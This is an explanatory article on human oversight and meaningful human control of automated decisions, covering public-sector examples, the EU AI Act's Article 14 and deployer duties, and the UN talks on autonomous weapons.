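# Meaningful human control and human oversight of AI in public decisions

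## Automated decisions by public authorities and the vocabulary of human involvement

Human oversight and meaningful human control are ideas about the role people should play when software makes or shapes a serious decision about someone. Human oversight is a requirement of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, under which people must be able to oversee certain "high-risk" AI systems effectively while those systems are in use. Meaningful human control comes from the international debate on autonomous weapons, where it means the demand that humans, not machines, make critical decisions and answer for them. Lawyers and researchers now apply both terms to welfare, migration and policing, but the terms arose from different concerns and may require different things of a public agency.

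An automated administrative decision is a public authority's decision about a person that software makes or substantially shapes. Several examples appear in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Police in Spain use the VioGén algorithm to assess the risk of domestic violence. Judges in the Basque Country consult EPV-R, which estimates how likely a person is to commit severe violence against a partner. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service sorted jobseekers into three categories by age, education and work history, and allocated support accordingly. Similarly, benefits agencies can score claims for likely fraud, and visa offices can sort applications by how long a review they need.

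The software used to automate a public decision need not be AI. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax office data and sent debt notices where the figures differed. The EDPS counts both rule-based systems like this one and machine learning as automated decision-making. Which type of system is used makes little difference to the person who receives the notice, but it greatly affects which law applies.

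### Full automation and decision support

In full automation, no person acts between the data input and the decision. In decision support, software scores, ranks or recommends, but an official formally decides. The distinction is clear in theory and has important consequences. European data protection law, for example, has special rules for decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

In an office, the line between human and automated decisions is harder to find. Before an official sees a score, software built by others has already selected and weighted the facts behind it. The EDPS therefore treats decision support as partial automation. Another well-known psychological problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. This includes failing to look for such information once the machine has given an answer.

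In 2017, Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced a tool that graded suspects as low, moderate or high risk for reoffending. Officers still decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a place on a rehabilitation programme, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they often followed the grade. This claim rests on press reports rather than a count of cases, and frequent agreement does not prove bias, since the grade may often have been right. But if officers accept a grade mainly because a machine produced it, the result is the same as if the machine had decided. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS does not class all recommendation tools as automated decision-makers, but it advises agencies whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that their decisions are automated and to set safeguards accordingly.

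### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Three labels describe the roles humans can have in overseeing such a system. For example, a benefits agency might use software that gives every claim a fraud score and proposes suspending payment when the score passes a threshold. A caseworker who must approve each suspension before it takes effect is *in the loop*. If suspensions take effect automatically but a supervisor monitors them on a dashboard and can halt any of them, the supervisor is *on the loop*. The director who decides whether the agency uses the score at all, for which benefits and at what threshold, is *in command*, even if the director never reviews individual claims.

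The labels are widely used in Europe in large part because of the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, which list all three as ways to achieve oversight. Readers of the guidelines define the labels differently. *Human Agency and Oversight* defines being in the loop as a capability for human intervention in every decision, while the law firm Pinsent Masons describes it as intervention at every stage of the system's lifecycle. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the legal newsletter In Principle, requires that the process be unable to finish without a person's conscious, active involvement. An official who could step in but never does would meet a definition based on capability but not In Principle's.

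In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish being in the loop from being on the loop by the person's causal role. Someone is in the loop if no decision can be issued without their contribution, and on the loop if decisions are issued by default but they can prevent or change them. The difference shows when an official who oversees benefit suspensions is off sick. If the official is in the loop, suspensions wait and claimants keep receiving their money, whereas if the official is on the loop, suspensions go ahead. Older scales of automation placed "runs if the human approves" one step below "runs unless the human vetoes", as though the second were only slightly more automatic. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between those two steps, and the sick-leave example suggests they are right.

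Baum and Laux also claim that being in the loop is not a form of oversight. A caseworker who has to click "approve" on every file, and does so without judging any of them, is part of the process and does not oversee it. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and placed to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially, which is the role of a switch. In practice, one person often holds both roles and has to run the process while keeping a critical distance from it, so Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent reviewer higher up. Their scheme is a proposal rather than a reading of the AI Act, and it fits the Act imperfectly because the Act's article on oversight includes a gate. As *In Principle* points out, two people must verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

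Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, look at how much the person's answer can change. They borrow from computability theory the notion of an oracle, an outside source that a program consults when it cannot work something out for itself, and cast the human as the oracle. A question to the human is "real" only if different answers open up different sets of possible outcomes, and the power to halt the machine does not count. This gives them three arrangements:

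- In trivial monitoring the program asks no real questions, and the person can only let it proceed or stop it.
- In an endpoint action the program asks one real question at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- In an involved interaction the program asks real questions repeatedly and carries on working from the answers.

Their example is a route planner, which may show the driver one route to accept or reject, show several to choose from, or plan the route with the driver from the start.

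Two careful schemes classify the caseworker differently if she can only accept or reject the proposed suspension. For Baum and Laux, she is in the loop because nothing happens without her sign-off. For Chiodo and colleagues, she is a trivial monitor, which they equate with being on the loop. In public administration, stopping the system is also seldom neutral. Rejecting a proposed suspension leaves a claimant with an income, while halting a benefit application leaves the applicant without one.

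*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) favours dropping the "loop" metaphor, which it traces to the remote control of robots. There, sens-or readings come back and instructions go out to the motors, forming a loop. A decision about a benefit has no such loop. People also say "keep me in the loop" when they only want to hear the news, so the phrase can suggest control where there is only information. The paper prefers to ask who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention has any effect. Those are better questions, but the labels remain useful for describing a person's place in the process, provided nobody takes them as evidence that the person's involvement does any good.

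Each position also has its own weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book on AI governance, describes approval of every output as the strongest but slowest control, which turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Monitoring is faster but depends on vigilance, which fades. Command from above (the book says "over the loop") works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. The book recommends layering the three according to the stakes, with individual approval for large sums or vulnerable people. For AI agents, which plan and act across long tasks, it considers approval of each action inherently impossible.

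### Four reasons for wanting a human

The most familiar reason for involving a person is to catch errors. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points to high error rates in tools for criminal justice, education, policing and welfare, and to bias against women, minorities and people on low incomes. He also cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants, which is a large part of why governments buy them. This reason for human involvement therefore weakens as the software improves. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, also note the awkwardness of an agency relying on people to check a system that it installed to do better than people.

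Officials who apply policy to particular people, such as social workers, police officers and judges, usually have some discretion, meaning that the law lets them choose between lawful outcomes. Green describes the tension between their duty to treat everyone alike by following rules and their duty to respond to the person in front of them. Software helps with following rules, but Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can serve what he calls individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to or generalisation from earlier ones. A statistical score is a generalisation from earlier cases, so it cannot meet this standard even with better data. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) makes a similar point about simpler technology, observing that some situations are too complex for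 an online form, and recommends leaving the assessor room for a tailored approach.

Respect for the person affected is another reason for human involvement. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned in a lecture reported in UKAuthority's *Judge sounds serf warning on digital public services* that an individual facing machine systems "loses all dignity in being subjected to their control". Green cites research in which people found evaluation by algorithms dehumanising. Someone may object on these grounds even to a correct decision, so evidence that a system is accurate cannot answer the objection.

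Someone should be accountable for the outcome of a public decision. Crootof and colleagues observe that societies have developed ways to question human decision-makers and find faults in their reasoning, whereas algorithms often obscure who intended what. A named official gives the claimant, and later a court, someone to question. But the official may become a scapegoat. When two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight control and training materials that covered it inadequately. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame and so protects the technology a "moral crumple zone".

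These reasons can support different arrangements for the same office. Suppose a fraud score wrongly flags 5 claimants in every 100, while caseworkers who can override it wrongly suspend 8. If the aim is to avoid errors, the agency should follow the score and have its staff test the software. If the aim is to treat each case on its merits or to show respect, a person should hear every claimant, and the agency should accept three more errors per 100 claimants. If the aim is to make someone answerable for each decision, a caseworker could sign every letter, but with 200 to sign in a day, she would be putting her name to decisions she had not really made. Binns also warns that human judgment may be unevenly distributed, so that some people get individual justice and others are judged by the score alone.

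### Two demands without an agreed definition

Lawmakers have mostly called for human involvement without saying which of these reasons they have in mind. Green collected 41 policy documents on government algorithms and found three approaches, which he orders from least to most stringent: restricting solely automated decisions, stressing that officials keep discretion, and requiring meaningful human input. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition in certain cases only if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review".

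This variety reflects the two traditions that give the subject its name. Under the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must build it so that people *can* oversee it. In Principle shows that it takes some legal argument to establish a matching duty for the agency that uses the system. In the weapons debate, the demand is that a human control the decision itself.

Neither "meaningful human control" nor "human oversight" has an agreed legal definition. Wilson and colleagues find the meaning of oversight under the AI Act "not yet clear in legal terms". The EDPS had to supply its own working definitions, which it says are not legal interpretations: oversight is "meaningful" if active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Chiodo and colleagues explain meaningful human control through the questions it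 was meant to raise, which do not yet amount to a standard: how much influence a person should have over an action, and how much cognitive and moral awareness that person needs.

An agency that uses a fraud score could therefore go wrong in two opposite ways. It could train a supervisor and give her a dashboard and a stop button, so that people can oversee the system, but no one decides any particular suspension. Or it could have a caseworker read and decide every file herself, so that she controls her decisions, but no one is in a position to notice that the score has been flagging the wrong people across a whole region.

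## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

EU lawmakers modelled the AI Act on product-safety law, which covers goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices. They prohibited a few uses of AI, and for a larger group of "high-risk" systems they set requirements that the maker must meet before the system goes into use. Human oversight is one of these requirements, which also include risk management, data quality, logging and accuracy. The Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

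Article 3 of the 2024 text defines 68 terms, including the two roles that divide up the responsibilities. The *provider* builds or commissions a system and then, under its own name, supplies it to others or starts using it. The *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. A benefits agency that buys a fraud-scoring system is a deployer. If it commissions the software and runs it under its own name, it is also the provider. Article 3 also defines "intended purpose", "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and "AI literacy", but not "human oversight", which is the title of Article 14 and recurs in the duties of deployers.

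Recital 27 comes closest to defining human oversight. It is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the Act but is not binding by itself. The recital says "human agency and oversight" means that AI serves people as a tool, respects their dignity and autonomy, and works in a way that people can appropriately control and oversee. This is of little use in a dispute over a suspended benefit because the explanation of oversight is circular.

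### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 has kept its 2024 wording. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text as of 27 July 2026, shows no changes made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act that month.

Article 14(1) requires high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. A fraud-scoring system could meet this requirement on delivery, before anyone at the agency has used it.

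Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that may arise when people use the system as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Of the common reasons for involving a person, this aim is closest to catching errors. It covers dignity only indirectly, as one of the fundamental rights at stake. If a claimant's score is accurate and does not discriminate, it would be hard to argue from paragraph 2 alone that she has a right to have an official consider her case on its merits.

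Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and divides them into two types. The provider builds some into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. Either type alone can be enough. In a fraud-scoring system, for example, the software might prevent a caseworker from suspending a payment until she has opened the file, while the agency might limit the number of files she handles in a day. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German association for electrical engineering, describes these as design and information duties for providers and operational duties for deployers. However, the provider identifies both types of measure and may never have seen the office where the deployer will apply them.

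Paragraph 4 lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it so as to detect and deal with anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
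- intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar.

The power to disregard or reverse an output matters most in public administration because it is the only item on the list that concerns the decision about one person. The stop button is better suited to a robot arm, which is usually safe when halted, than to a benefits payment system. Halting payments may leave thousands of people without money, and the provider has to work out what a "safe state" would be for them. Awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, which a provider can encourage with an on-screen warning but cannot guarantee.

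Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, typically by their faces. Under Article 14(5), two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. No other part of Article 14 makes human confirmation a condition of acting. Recital 73 lightens this requirement by allowing one of the two to be the operator and automatic log entries to suffice as the record of their checks.

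The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are the fields in which public authorities have most reason to use the technology. Article 14 sets no criteria for deciding when the rule is disproportionate. Police forces that search recorded footage are still subject to a weaker rule in Article 26(10), which forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

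### What falls to the agency

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the Act does not define these terms. In a benefits office, authority would presumably mean that the caseworker can reject a score without asking a manager, and support might include enough time to read the file. Article 26(3) lets the agency organise its own staff and resources when it implements the provider's measures.

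Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its logs. If they have reason to think its use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. This is the closest the Act comes to a general duty to intervene, but it concerns the system as a whole and would not oblige a caseworker to correct one wrong score.

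Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems discussed here. They have to set out:

- the process in which they will use the system, and for how long and how often;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the risks to them;
- how they will implement human oversight;
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

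The agency notifies the market surveillance authority of the results of the assessment. This assessment is the obvious place to find out how an agency intends to oversee its software, but the authority does not have to approve it, and the description of oversight in it follows the provider's instructions.

Article 86 gives an affected person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A claimant could learn, for example, that a score triggered the suspension of her benefit. She could not use Article 86 to make an official reconsider the case; for that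 she would need national rights of appeal or, if the decision was solely automated, data protection law.

### Public-sector uses and the way out of the high-risk class

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and most software in public offices counts as high-risk only if its use appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) go through the list with examples. The police uses include estimating a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, as VioGén does in Spain, and of offending or reoffending, which was the purpose of the Durham tool. In migration, the list covers helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications and assessing the risks posed by people who want to enter a country. Other entries concern schools and universities, emergency calls and the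 courts.

For welfare, the entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Commission interprets this broadly. It classifies software that only flags sickness-benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a case handler then takes over, because the flag itself can delay or suspend a payment. It also classifies software that ranks older people for scarce hours of home care as high-risk. The entry does not cover tax relief or software that only sends an application to the right desk.

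The software must also count as AI under the Act, meaning it infers from its input how to generate an output. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system does this. Robodebt's comparison of two income figures would probably not have qualified, so an EU agency could repeat that scheme without having to comply with Article 14.

An agency cannot lower a system's risk class by adding a person to the process. The European Commission treats the system's intended purpose as decisive and rejects the idea that a provider could avoid the classification simply by requiring human involvement. Otherwise, an official's signature would be enough to exempt a system from the rules on human oversight.

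Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must be intended for one of four things: performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of finished human work, detecting patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or preparing for an assessment. Under Recital 53, a system has no material influence if it does not affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of the decision. The exemption does not cover any system that profiles people by automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability, health or economic situation. A system that gives individual claimants a fraud score would normally do this, so it would remain high-risk.

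According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, the provider makes this assessment itself. It must document its reasoning before the system goes into use and give the documents to the national authorities on request.

The draft guidelines exempt a tool that gives a case handler the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance, but classify a chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular applicant's eligibility as high-risk. They exempt software that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits, because it only summarises and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. They also exempt software that transcribes and summarises an interview, provided the case handler was present and can check the summary.

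These last two examples are hard to reconcile with the Commission's own view of human involvement. A summary that omits one diagnosis can change the decision unless the case handler reads the reports, and agencies buy such software so that staff can read less. Once the tool is exempt, its provider has no duty under Article 14 to warn the case handler about automation bias or to make omissions easy to spot, even though the exemption assumes the careful review that Article 14 is supposed to make possible.

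### From the expert group to the final text

The Commission's expert group made "human agency and oversight" the first of seven requirements in its 2019 ethics guidelines. The group also proposed that a system needs more testing and stricter governance the less oversight people can exercise over it.

The Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI was more concrete about individual decisions and gave four examples of human oversight. A person might have to validate an output before it takes effect, so that, for example, only a human may reject an application for social security benefits. A person might instead review the output afterwards, as with a refused credit card application. Someone might monitor the system and be able to stop it, as in a driverless car. The designers might also limit in advance what the system can do.

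The Commission's proposal of April 2021 left out that rule for social security. It made oversight a design requirement, with much the same structure as today's Article 14, including the five abilities. Under the proposal, overseers were to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The final text has "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", which is less demanding but, unlike full understanding, possible with a large neural network.

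The Council's position of December 2022 added the exception for police and borders to the two-person check. It also required deployers to assign competent, trained and authorised people to human oversight, whereas the proposal had mentioned such people only in connection with the provider's measures. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 contained the fundamental rights assessment and the right to an explanation, which survive in Articles 27 and 86. Parliament also wanted a new article of general principles, including a definition of "human agency and oversight". In the final negotiations, lawmakers dropped the article and moved the definition, almost word for word, to recital 27. Article 3 therefore lacks such a definition because lawmakers chose not to enact the one they had.

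### The title in five languages

The same requirement is sometimes called "human supervision" in English, usually in a translation from another language. The official language versions use different nouns, and some use one word in the title and another in the first paragraph.

| Language | Title of Article 14 | Wording in paragraph 1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | Human oversight | effectively overseen |
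| French | Contrôle humain | contrôle effectif |
| Spanish | Supervisión humana | vigilados de manera efectiva |
| German | Menschliche Aufsicht | wirksam beaufsichtigt |
| Italian | Sorveglianza umana | efficacemente supervisionati |

All official language versions of an EU regulation are equally authentic. When they differ, the Court of Justice of the EU interprets the provision based on the purpose and general scheme of the rules, rather than simply following one version.

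The French "contrôle" resembles the English "control", but it often means a check or an inspection, such as a ticket inspection or a tax audit, and does not imply command over the thing inspected. The German "Aufsicht" is also used for the regulation of banks, which suggests someone who stands apart from the operation and examines it. Spanish has "supervisión" in the title and a verb for watching over in the text, while Italian does almost the reverse. The translators evidently treated these words as synonyms. The choice of noun does not change what a provider has to build, because the aim in paragraph 2 and the five abilities in paragraph 4 are the same in every version.

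The French wording of the AI Act may still affect what people expect. "Meaningful human control" in French is "contrôle humain significatif", so a French official finds the noun "contrôle" in both the Act and the weapons debate, and could easily assume that both demand the same thing. The Act's adjective, "effectif", means real or actual in everyday French, although lawyers also use it for "effective", as in the right to an effective remedy. The everyday meaning sets a lower bar, because it requires only that oversight takes place, not that it works.

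### Is the missing definition a defect?

Critics of the Act can point out that Article 14 sets no threshold for overseeing a system "effectively". Suppose a score wrongly flags 100 claimants and caseworkers catch 30 of the errors. Article 14 provides no test for whether that is effective oversight, and no baseline for comparison. The baseline could be the software running alone, officials working without it, or a target the provider sets for itself. Two providers could therefore test the same product in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

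Another complaint is that the Act creates no duty to intervene. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override an output, but not that they do so, and Article 26 requires the agency to assign this task to someone suitable. A caseworker who notices a wrong score and lets it through does not breach either article by doing so, and neither does her employer if it gave her training, authority and enough time. The decision may well be unlawful under national law, but that would have been true without the AI Act.

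The product-safety model focuses on preventing harm, but a court reviewing an administrative decision examines who had the legal power to take it, whether that person used the discretion the law gave them, and whether they heard the claimant and gave reasons. A decision can be accurate and harmless and still fail on any of these grounds. Article 14 does not require the overseer to be the official with power to decide. An agency could assign the role to a technician who monitors error rates and never sees a claimant's letter, and for some systems this would be a sensible choice.

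A list of abilities is arguably more useful than a definition. Annex III ranges from face recognition to exam scoring, and a definition general enough to cover everything on it would probably be as uninformative as recital 27. A tester can check abilities one at a time, such as whether a caseworker can reverse a score and whether she can explain what it means. The details can then go into technical standards, which the Commission's research centre, the JRC, regards as defining how to meet the Act's requirements in practice. The Act also does not displace administrative law, since Article 26(3) expressly preserves the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law.

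Much of this is persuasive. A definition in Article 3 would not have set a threshold for "effectively", and Parliament's version certainly would not have. But the list does not supply the missing duty, because it describes what an overseer can do without requiring her to do it. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" also makes every item negotiable. If there is a defect, it is in Article 26 more than in Article 3. A sentence in Article 26 requiring agencies to make sure that their overseers actually examine outputs, and act on the errors they find, would have achieved more than any definition.

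### Dates, guidelines and the standard in December 2026

None of the duties in Articles 14, 26 and 27 applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The Digital Omnibus, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, but the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, so it will have little effect until the classification rules apply.

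The European Commission explains that the Act applies to systems already in use before the cut-off date only if their design changes significantly, but that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that installed a fraud-scoring system in early 2026 could therefore run it unchanged for more than four years before Article 14 applies to it. The deadline is the end of 2030 for AI components of the EU's large shared databases, several of which serve border control and asylum.

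Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Omnibus merely gave Brussels more time, and calls its changes "more cosmetic than real". This is accurate for human oversight, since the Omnibus moved the dates without changing the text of Article 14. Those who find Article 14 too weak have the same reason to be disappointed.

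The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems are also late. Article 6 set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the Commission published its draft only on 19 May. In September, a summary page on its website, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described them as a draft. Secure Privacy, a seller of compliance software, reports that the Commission will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, while *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an earlier commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, mentions no formal timetable. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and they deal only with classification. An agency organising its oversight would need the separate guidelines that the Commission plans on the requirements themselves and on the duties of providers and deployers.

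Technical standards are supposed to supply the remaining detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requested and whose reference appears in the Official Journal. If a provider follows one, the authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirement. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard so far, on quality management. The others were still in development.

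One of the unfinished standards is on human oversight. In February 2026 VDE expected part 1 of EN 18229 to cover the subject, but by August it had its own part, EN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. Its table of contents lists a section of terms related to human oversight, so the standard may supply the definition that lawmakers left out. Other headings cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output.

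The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these categories is for approval of each decision before it takes effect, which was the White Paper's model for refusing social security. The draft does have a section on prior review for remote biometric identification, with requirements on the reviewers' competence and independence. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the notice of the draft from the British standards body BSI, describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft contains less about the work of agencies that buy software from those organisations.

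## Meaningful human control in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not cover autonomous weapons for military use. States discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Campaigners and many governments have called for "meaningful human control" since the talks began.

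### A phrase from a campaign briefing

Article 36, a British organisation that works to reduce the harm weapons cause, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. The British government had said that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that this meant little until the government explained what kind of control it had in mind, and asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

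Article 36 explained its reasoning in later papers. Almost nobody accepts a machine that uses force with no human control at all. But a soldier who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, has little control either. "Meaningful" stands for whatever separates her from someone who really decides, and Article 36 left states to work out what that is. A caseworker who approves every proposed suspension unread is in much the same position as the soldier, which helps explain why people later applied the phrase to civilian software, and why philosophers tried to specify what it requires, using conditions such as tracking and tracing.

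In November 2013, the CCW's parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on "emerging technologies in the areas of lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the first meeting, some delegations found meaningful human control a useful way to approach autonomy, while others said the idea needed more study. The experts had no power to adopt rules. In December 2016 the parties replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the GGE consists of state delegations. The Red Cross and campaign groups can speak but take no part in its consensus decisions.

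### Why the United States preferred "judgment"

The United States had a policy on autonomous weapons before Article 36 began using the slogan "meaningful human control". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, requires that the people who command and operate autonomous weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Few other states had any guidelines on the subject, and a February 2015 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the United States "a notable exception". The Department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023 and kept the phrase about human judgment. Sari (2026), a paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, points out that the directive defines an "operator" as a person, so a human must make any assessment that the directive reserves to the operator.

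US officials chose the words "appropriate" and "judgment" deliberately. "Appropriate" reflects their view that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. A ship's defence against incoming missiles may have to fire within seconds, whereas a commander planning a strike on a building may have days to decide. "Judgment" refers to the decision to use force, while "control" refers to the handling of the weapon. In a 2018 working paper to the GGE, the US delegation argued that an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon still exercises little or no judgement over the use of force if they reflexively approve each strike it recommends.

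This is nearly the same example that Article 36 had used to argue for *meaningful* control. Both Article 36 and the United States objected to an operator pressing a button by reflex, but they disagreed over the remedy. Article 36 wanted a legal minimum of human control for every attack, while the United States wanted each military to decide what the circumstances called for. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum, because a commander can always argue that a brief look was appropriate.

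Among the other states, some found "meaningful" too vague to apply and others found it too demanding. A government can hold both views at once, because a state that accepts an undefined word cannot tell what it has agreed to, and a court or a rival may later choose the strictest reading. On that reading, a person would have to supervise every engagement, and missile defences that armed forces already use would be unlawful.

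### Eleven principles without the phrase

The GGE agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added one in 2019, and the CCW's parties endorsed all eleven that November. They are not binding. Several concern other matters, such as keeping weapons out of the hands of terrorists, protecting peaceful technology and avoiding descriptions of machines as if they were human. Three deal with the role of people:

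- Humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
- Human-machine interaction should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with international law. It can take various forms and occur at various stages of the weapon's life, and its quality and extent depend on the operational context and on the weapon.
- States should ensure accountability, including by operating such systems within a responsible chain of human command and control.

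The second of these was the one added in 2019, where a rule on meaningful human control might have gone. "Interaction" is a neutral word, since pressing a button without reading the information shown is also an interaction. The principles therefore establish who is responsible for an attack but specify very little about what that person must know or do beforehand.

In 2023 the parties gave the GGE the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Because the final words left the form of the instrument open, states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could work on the same document. From 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round. Its central phrase was "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. "Control" came from the campaigners and "judgement"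 from the Americans, and "context-appropriate" replaced the American "appropriate".

In May 2025 the chair asked delegations whether people must always control or oversee a weapon while it selects and engages targets. The alternative he offered, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, was that in some situations people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system begins to operate. By the final session most delegations accepted this alternative, including several that wanted a treaty.

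### The rolling text of 18 December 2025

A preamble to the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) states that the group had "provisionally found consensus" on the wording, but that nothing was final until everything was. The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening during those steps. A system still fits this description if an operator sets the target's parameters in advance.

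Under this description, a weapon would not be autonomous if a person approved each target. Human control therefore has to come mostly from decisions people make before launch and from whatever ability they keep to stop the weapon.

Box III contains the rules on use. Paragraph 6 states that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, in particular international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). It names three of that law's requirements. *Distinction* means attacking only combatants and military objects. *Proportionality* rules out attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. *Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians.

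Under paragraph 7, states "should" ensure such judgement and control through these measures, among others:

- The weapon operates under a responsible chain of command and control. A human assesses the legal obligations, particularly as regards the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets, and has due regard for ethical considerations.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements it can undertake autonomously.
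- The system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, "and/or" it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and engages only military objects.

Suppose a commander wants to send out a drone that searches for enemy air-defence radars and attacks the ones it finds. Under paragraph 7, she or someone else in the chain of command would first judge whether radars in that area are lawful targets and how many civilians live near them. She might then limit the drone to a valley ten kilometres long, forty minutes and two attacks. If it found no radars, the drone could not add trucks to its list of targets. But nobody would look at each radar before the drone struck it. In the terms of the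 European ethics guidelines, she would be in command of the drone, but she would be on the loop only if she could still call it off.

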